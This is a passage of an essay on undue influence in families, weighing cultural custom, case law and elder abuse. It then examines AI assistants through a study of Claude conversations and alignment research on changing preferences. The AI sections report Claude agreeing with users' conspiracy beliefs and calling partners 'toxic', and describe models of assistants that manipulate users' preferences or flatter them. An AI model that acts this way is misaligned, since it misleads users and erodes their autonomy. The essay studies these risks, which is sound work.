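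The value of a marker can vary greatly between families, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that in families where parents normally speak for themselves, a son does the talking in 50% of cases with undue influence and 5% of cases without it, a likelihood ratio of 10. In families where the eldest son normally speaks for everyone, the figures might be 90% and 80%, a ratio of about 1.1. The lawyer would then learn almost nothing from hearing him do the talking. But she shouldn't feel reassured either, because the custom doesn't make undue influence any less likely than it was before she noticed the marker.

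Custom can also make a marker more informative. Secrecy was weak evidence in the widow's case, but some families discuss every important decision with uncles and daughters. If none of them has heard about a will, the secrecy is harder to explain innocently.

| What the lawyer notices | What the family's custom could explain | What would still be a warning |
|---|---|---|
| The son speaks for his father | He also does so at the bank and the clinic, and his father corrects him | He changes his father's answers or stops him from replying |
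| The son receives the house | Eldest sons in this family have inherited before and looked after their parents | Other relatives have never heard of such a custom |
| The daughters receive less | They know about the will, and their father helped them buy their own homes | The son has told his father to hide the will from people he normally consults |
| The father depends on his son | The son manages his money and takes him to appointments | The son threatens him with a nursing home, or with losing his right to stay in Canada |
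| The son dislikes leaving the room | He is offended but goes once the lawyer explains | The father, seen alone, is afraid of what will happen if he gives the wrong answer |

The British Columbia Law Institute considers a private interview even more important when a family makes decisions collectively. It advises against using a relative as the interpreter unless nobody else can understand the client. To avoid humiliating the son, the lawyer can truthfully tell him that the private interview protects him too, because his brother and sisters would find it harder to challenge a will that their father had explained without him in the room.

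She should pay more attention to what the father tells her than to how he looks. The Institute's guide cites research in which observers distinguished truthful speakers from liars only about 54% of the time. It recommends asking questions the client has not prepared for, such as what he hopes the beneficiary will do with the gift. If the father wants his son to keep a room for the daughters when they visit, he has probably thought about the will himself. In one of the guide's invented cases, a mother waits until her son has left a video call, then tells the notary she is too exhausted to argue with him. Custom might explain why the son joined the call, but it does not explain why his mother had to give in to get some peace.

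### Custom in court

Judges have sometimes treated custom as evidence that one person had influence over another. One of the eight wives in *Etridge*, Mrs Coleman, was a Hasidic Jew. The trial judge accepted that her upbringing had taught her to obey her husband in business matters, which supported her claim that he had influence over her. She still lost, because the bank was entitled to rely on confirmation that she had received legal advice.

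Courts in British India gave special protection to women who lived in seclusion. Anyone who relied on such a woman's deed had to prove that she had understood it, a rule that protected her without condemning her way of life. In *Farid-un-Nisa v Mukhtar Ahmad* (1925), the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for India, required the deed to be the woman's mental act as well as her physical one.

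The Supreme Court of India has refused to treat family closeness as suspicious in itself. In *Subhas Chandra Das Mushib v Ganga Prosad Das Mushib* (1967), it upheld an old man's gift of some of his property to a grandson. It held that old age and close kinship did not create a presumption of undue influence, and that such a gift was not unconscionable on its face.

In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1929), a Privy Council case from Singapore, an elderly Malay woman who could not read had given nearly all her property to the nephew who managed her affairs. An independent lawyer had advised her, but he didn't know how little she would have left and didn't explain that she could leave the property by will instead. The judges set the gift aside because this advice was inadequate whatever the custom, so they did not have to decide how far a Malay aunt ought to rely on her nephew. The father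 in Vancouver is better protected, since he can still change a will if his son disappoints him.

Later courts in Singapore have applied English law to people who guaranteed their relatives' debts. A 2013 summary of Mindy Chen-Wishart's research, posted on the comparative law blog Juris Diversitas, reports that these courts have reached markedly different results while claiming to apply the same doctrine. This is consistent with her view that the norms of a relationship help decide which influence is undue. Harding, in *The Diffusion of Common Law in the Straits Settlements*, is more optimistic that judges can handle such differences. He studied how colonial courts in and around Singapore dealt with Chinese custom and concluded, partly from a case study on undue influence, that ordinary judicial reasoning can generally bridge the gap between law and society.

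### Majority norms and excuses for coercion

Critics can fairly object that the usual markers of undue influence measure minority families against the majority's habits. Those habits can also change quickly. Blackhall and colleagues cite surveys in which, in 1961, 90% of American doctors did not tell patients they had cancer, but by 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. A Korean son who kept a diagnosis from his mother in 1995 was doing what most American doctors did in 1961. Blackhall and colleagues warn that forcing patients to decide for themselves, against their deepest values, may be another form of paternalism.

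Suspicion can also do more harm in some communities than in others. The British Columbia guide notes that some Indigenous clients may feel unsafe when a lawyer asks who lives with them, because child welfare authorities have asked similar questions before intervening in their communities. A routine question can therefore do an innocent family much more harm than brief embarrassment.

However, an appeal to custom can also excuse coercion. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that protecting a group's customs often means protecting the power of its men over its women. She was especially concerned about what happens inside the home, where outsiders rarely look. The Malaysian article *The Hidden Threat Elder Financial Abuse in Malaysia* (2025) cites research in which older women often felt obliged to give money, land or other valuables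 to younger relatives. People can sincerely feel such an obligation, but relatives can also exploit it without any open pressure.

People may be unhappy even when they don't complain. The National Center on Elder Abuse describes silence and endurance as virtues that may stop Asian American and Pacific Islander elders from reporting mistreatment. In one survey of such elders, more than 73% did not at first know about Adult Protective Services. *Elder Financial Abuse Experience*, based on interviews with older people in Malaysia, also found under-reporting when the abuser was a relative.

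Emigration can reverse the balance of power within a family while leaving its customs in place. In a traditional household, the father may hold authority, and a son who speaks for him is carrying out his orders. But according to the National Center on Elder Abuse, many Korean immigrant elders in one study relied on their children to manage bank accounts, use cash cards or collect benefits. A son in this position may still show his father the customary respect, even though he now controls the money and translates for him.

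It also matters who describes the custom. Okin pointed out that the people who speak for a group are often its older men. If the lawyer asks the eldest son whether eldest sons inherit in his family, his answer may be biased because he stands to get the house.

### The family's own past practice

A lawyer can find out what this family has done before, rather than rely on the majority's habits or the son's account. She could ask who inherited the grandparents' home, who cared for them, and whether the son spoke for his father before they emigrated. She could then check the answers with the daughters and against old property records. If the father's elder brother received the family farm and looked after their parents, the will needs little further explanation. If the grandparents divided everything equally, the son's appeal to family custom is much less convincing.

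This comparison largely answers the objection about majority norms, but it can be unfair to someone who breaks with custom. Suppose the father leaves the house to his youngest daughter because she nursed him. Past practice would make her look suspicious, and her eldest brother could use the family's history against her. But the father may have changed his mind. Since 1991, South Korea's own law has given sons and daughters equal shares when a parent dies without a will.

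Comparing a decision with the family's past practice does much less to answer the objection about coercion, because it can only detect a change. If a husband has told his wife what to sign for fifty years, the latest document he dictates will match that practice. Emigration also weakens the comparison, because it can change who holds power in the family. A father who once owned the land and could disinherit a disobedient son may now be unable to read his own bank statements.

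A family's past practice can help explain who speaks and who inherits, but it should not excuse threats, lies or fear. If relatives are expected to obey, the lawyer could ask whether the client has ever refused a relative's request and what happened afterwards. A mother who once stopped her sons from selling a field, and kept their respect, may well be following custom freely when she leaves them the house. If nobody can remember a client refusing anything, she may be content or frightened. The family's history will not show which, so the lawyer would have to talk to her alone, probably more than once, with an interpreter who has no connection to the family.

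## What conversations with AI assistants show

A lawyer can seldom find out what a son has been telling his father at home, but when the influence comes from an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, the exchange is in writing. If the words alone were enough to distinguish manipulation from a free change of mind, these records would be a good place to see it.

### One week of conversations with Claude

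In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really her own, or act in ways that did not fit her values. These effects overlap with undue influence, but they can occur without anyone benefiting.

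Language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as requests for computer code, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on a scale from none to severe. It mostly rated the potential for harm, not actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or what she did next. The researchers compare this with a doctor, who has the potential to mislead a patient because he both controls her prescriptions and explains her illness to her, even if he never misleads her.

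Among the problems rated severe, the most common was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, Claude had agreed with users that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of problem appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. The 8% includes much milder cases than the 0.076%. One very confident verdict on a major life decision can be enough for a moderate rating, so a widow who asked once whether to remarry and got a firm yes might be included.

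The study also bears on false accusations. The possible distortions most often concerned what another person thought or felt, and they usually arose because Claude agreed with what the user already believed. It called some users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave. Some of those partners were presumably abusive, but nobody knows how many. If the widow's daughter describes the man from the bridge club to an assistant that tends to agree with her, she may become certain he is a manipulator, even though the assistant has heard only her side.

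The study can't show how often people use assistants to manipulate somebody else. The first model also discarded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so a partner's request for help forging a tax bill would probably be missing from the results.

### Why dependence alone does not count

Sharma and colleagues also rated whether users treated Claude as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, relied on it to function, or were in a vulnerable state. They call these amplifying factors, which may make harm more likely but aren't harm themselves. They reason that people often defer to others properly, as patients do to doctors and children to parents, and that some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. In the researchers' view, deference does harm only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that don't fit the person's own values.

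The figures support this choice, because counting vulnerability as harm would mostly have picked out people who were going through a very hard time. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, roughly four times as many as showed severe potential for reality distortion. Even if every conversation with that potential had involved a severely vulnerable user, about three-quarters of the conversations with severely vulnerable users would not have shown it.

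As each amplifying factor became more severe, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm generally rose, as did the share in which harm seemed to have occurred. But the same model rated everything from the same text, so a distressed tone may have raised several ratings at once.

The rating rules include long lists of innocent behaviour, whereas the California screening form has no box for evidence against undue influence. Long conversations, intimate disclosures and questions about every part of life do not by themselves count as dependence. The rater has to consider what happens when the assistant is unavailable. The same question would be useful about a new partner. A visitor learns more from whether the widow can enjoy a weekend without him than from how many weekends they spend together. The question is less useful about a carer, because a woman who cannot get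 out of bed unaided will struggle without her carer, however honest he is.

### Regret as a test

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. For value judgments, they counted a case only if the user had taken on a value from the assistant and later expressed regret or discomfort about it, or disowned it, because of the assistant's influence. They didn't count regret that the user traced to her therapist or to life in general, or regret about an action that merely turned out badly.

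The rules also describe legitimate development. A person refining her own values pushes back, feels clarity or relief, and reaches a position that fits her deeper commitments. She tends to say "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me".

In the December conversations, the researchers detected no case of value distortion that met both conditions. Such a test produces few false positives, because people who are glad they freely changed their minds have no reason to complain that somebody talked them into it. It would clear the happy widow and almost every contented convert. It can still be wrong, because regret can have other causes. Miss Allcard, for example, asked for her gifts back only after she had left the Anglican sisterhood and become a Roman Catholic.

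The test misses anyone who stays content, and the more thoroughly someone has changed a person's values, the less likely she is to object. It also misses people who have regrets but don't return to the same conversation to say so. Suppose that 1,000 people had taken on values that were not their own, that one in five eventually regretted it, and that one in 50 of those went back to tell the assistant. The researchers would have found four cases. Finding none is therefore compatible with a good deal of harm. The researchers acknowledge this, comparing it to the way people can lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later. The phrase "I've decided" doesn't prove much either, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily explained decisions they had not made.

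The researchers counted a belief if it was false or unfounded and the user showed that she had adopted or deepened it because of the conversation. She did not have to regret it. They detected this in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and most of the users they describe still believed what Claude had told them. The rule for actions again required regret or something close to it, and they detected such cases in 0.018% of conversations. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and then felt that "it wasn't me".

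A false belief can reveal a problem while the person is still happy, which regret cannot do. That is why the false tax bill is useful evidence in the widow's case. But someone has to know the belief is false. Claude Opus 4.5 judged this from the conversation alone, and a user who says her brother is hiding money from her may be right.

Users' approval, like their contentment, is not a reliable sign that nothing is wrong. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated favourably more often than average, as were those in which users had adopted false beliefs.

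### What the agreement figures leave out

To check the model's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. The person and the model agreed exactly on 74% of them and were within one level on 96%. Despite this agreement, these figures do not give a false-positive rate.

One reason is that "within one level" counts some false positives as successes. If the person chose moderate and the model chose severe, they agreed by this measure, although only the model's rating would add to the count of severe cases. The researchers also deliberately included many conversations that an earlier model had rated severe. This was sensible, since a random 50 would probably have contained none, but it left few ordinary conversations for testing how often the model gave false positives.

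The test was also much too small for such a rare event. The 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of the 110,233 that the larger model rated. If that model wrongly rated one in a hundred harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone could account for nearly the whole figure. A model with that error rate would still rate 50 harmless conversations without a mistake about 60% of the time. To show with reasonable confidence that its error rate was below one in a thousand, the researchers would have needed about 3,000 harmless conversations with no mistakes.

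None of this shows that the severe cases were false alarms. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise, and in a separate test the first model made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. The figures also describe Claude in late 2025 and may not hold for newer models or other companies' assistants.

### When the user's wishes change

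An assistant may also have to act for someone whom another person is influencing. Suppose the widow has an assistant that reads her email, pays her bills and writes her letters. Last year she told it that her house would go to her children. Now she asks it to write to a lawyer and arrange for the house to go to her partner, so it has to serve either her earlier wish or her new one.

Developers usually train AI systems as if a person's preferences stayed the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model without that assumption. At each step the person is in a mental state θ, which covers her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. In each state she scores the assistant's actions differently, by a function R_θ. The assistant's action *a* affects both the next situation *s′* and her next mental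 state *θ′*, with probability

T(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

so it can change the very standard by which she judges it.

In their simplest example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 at first, but it makes him a believer, who scores each further showing at +100. An assistant that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. The researchers point out that the same mathematics can also describe a case in which the influence seems welcome. The mathematical structure alone may therefore not determine whether the assistant should act, just as a neighbour's description of the widow does not determine whether her partner has deceived her.

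Carroll and colleagues compared eight methods of deciding which preferences an assistant should serve and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or was too cautious to be useful. The table applies six of these methods to the widow's letter.

| Whose wishes the assistant serves | Happy widow | Deceived widow |
|---|---|---|
| Hers when she first began using it | Resists a will she wants | Resists a will that rests on lies |
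| Hers now | Writes the letter | Writes the letter |
| Hers at the end, looking back | Writes the letter | Writes the letter, if the deception lasts |
| Those she would have had without the assistant | Writes the letter | Writes the letter, since her partner would have deceived her anyway |
| Every version of her, acting only if none would rather it did nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| The version it considers the right one, such as the widow with full information | Writes the letter | Refuses, if it knows about the lies |

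Only the last rule treats the two women differently, and it works only if the assistant already knows what her partner has done. The fourth fails because Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. This baseline suits their purpose of restraining the assistant, but it doesn't protect against influence from anyone else, because her partner's lies are part of what would have happened.

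An assistant that aims to please could also make things worse. In another of their examples, Alice asks for help eating healthily, and her assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to keep going. Similarly, an assistant might learn that the widow is happier when it tells her not to worry about the tax bill.

### Legitimate change

If the assistant cannot rely on any fixed set of wishes, it might consider how the wishes changed. In *1. Premise one*, the first in a series of essays on this problem, Ammann (2023) claims that people's values are malleable. The series then distinguishes legitimate changes of value from illegitimate ones by the process that produced them. Two people can both come to love jazz, one legitimately and one not, so the distinction does not depend on whether loving jazz is good. This fits the widow's case because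 her children may be right to object to her partner's methods even if he would make a good husband.

Ammann's distinction is easier to accept than to apply. People sometimes choose their way into a position they cannot retreat from, so directing a change oneself may not be enough to make it legitimate. Miss Allcard freely chose her vow of obedience, which then stopped her from seeking outside advice without permission. Anyone defining legitimate change has to decide whether her first free choice makes everything that followed legitimate.

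Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish two kinds of change. In the first, a person's wishes change because she has learned something or thought harder. An assistant can in principle handle this by working out what she would want if she were better informed. This approach covers the tax bill and the claim that a woman's children only want her money, because both are matters of fact. In the second kind, a person comes to care about different things without becoming better or worse informed, as the happy widow did when she fell in love. More information would not show whether the old wish or the new one should count.

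For such cases, Tan and colleagues propose that an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of simply maximizing how well it satisfies its user's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Human professions already work somewhat like this. A good lawyer sees the client alone and explains what the gift will cost him, without deciding whether his love is genuine. But the widow, her partner and her children would probably disagree about what a good assistant should do, and the children's view would partly reflect their interest in the house.

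People also have preferences about how their preferences change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of someone who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that chooses what to show people could ask for consent before showing something likely to change their tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers. They concede that this would not end manipulation, because a system could first change the user's preferences about change. A patient partner could do the same to the widow by persuading her that a loving wife doesn't check up on her husband.

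### What the widow's assistant could do

In practice, the assistant can obey, ask the widow about her request, delay it, or alert a relative.

| Response | Information gained | Privacy lost | Harm if she is acting freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | None | None | None |
| Ask her | Little from "Are you sure?", more from a fact the assistant can check | Little, unless her partner reads her messages | Brief annoyance |
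| Delay | Some, if the pressure on her stops in the meantime | Little | Small for a will, possibly large for an urgent payment |
| Alert a relative | Possibly a lot, if the relative knows the facts | A great deal, and she cannot get it back | A family quarrel, and perhaps the end of her trust in the assistant |

The best choice depends on what the widow has asked for. A letter to a lawyer commits her to nothing and leads to someone who can see her alone. The assistant can't do that, because it can't be sure who is typing or reading over her shoulder. It could therefore write the letter and mention, as it would to any user making a will, that she should choose the lawyer herself and meet them without her partner. Refusing would insult her if she is happy in the relationship, and it might leave her with only the lawyer her partner had picked if she is being deceived.

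Paying the false tax bill is different, because the money may be gone within minutes. Before paying, the assistant could compare the bill with her earlier ones and suggest that she ring the tax office on its published number. An honest partner has no reason to mind, and if the bill is false, she finds out for herself and can decide what to do about him. A short delay while she checks makes sense if a real bill would not become overdue. Waiting a week without checking would achieve less, since her partner would be there all week to reassure her.

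Alerting her daughter has the most serious disadvantages. Like a broker's call to a trusted contact, it could reveal a relationship that the mother has kept private. The daughter also stands to inherit, and in some families the daughter is the one applying the pressure.

Automatic alerts would also wrongly flag far more people than the accuracy of a single rating suggests, because an assistant can rate every conversation. Suppose it wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in a thousand, and people have 300 conversations a year. If the mistakes are independent, it will flag about 26% of innocent users within a year, or roughly 259,000 people among a million older users. If someone forces or misleads 0.1% of those million users over a will or other document in that year, as in the Canadian survey, there are 1,000 victims. Even if the assistant found them all, only about one flagged user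 in 260 would be a victim. In reality, the mistakes would cluster on certain people, such as someone who often writes about her unhappy family. The assistant would then flag fewer innocent people, but it would flag the same ones repeatedly.

Under the earlier rule for weighing the two kinds of error, a warning this weak could justify a harmless question but not a call to the family. An alert would be easier to defend if the widow had chosen the contact herself before anyone was influencing her, as bank customers can. When she sets up the assistant, she could tell it to check any unusual bill, wait two days before any very large payment, and ring a particular old friend if she seems to be in trouble.

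Such instructions should cover only how the assistant checks a decision. If she also told it never to let her change her will, her earlier wishes would override her later ones, which is also the problem with the first rule Carroll and colleagues compare. She would also need to be able to cancel the instructions, but if cancellation took effect immediately, a partner with her phone could cancel them. Delaying cancellation by a few weeks and notifying the friend would make this harder while leaving her free to change her mind.
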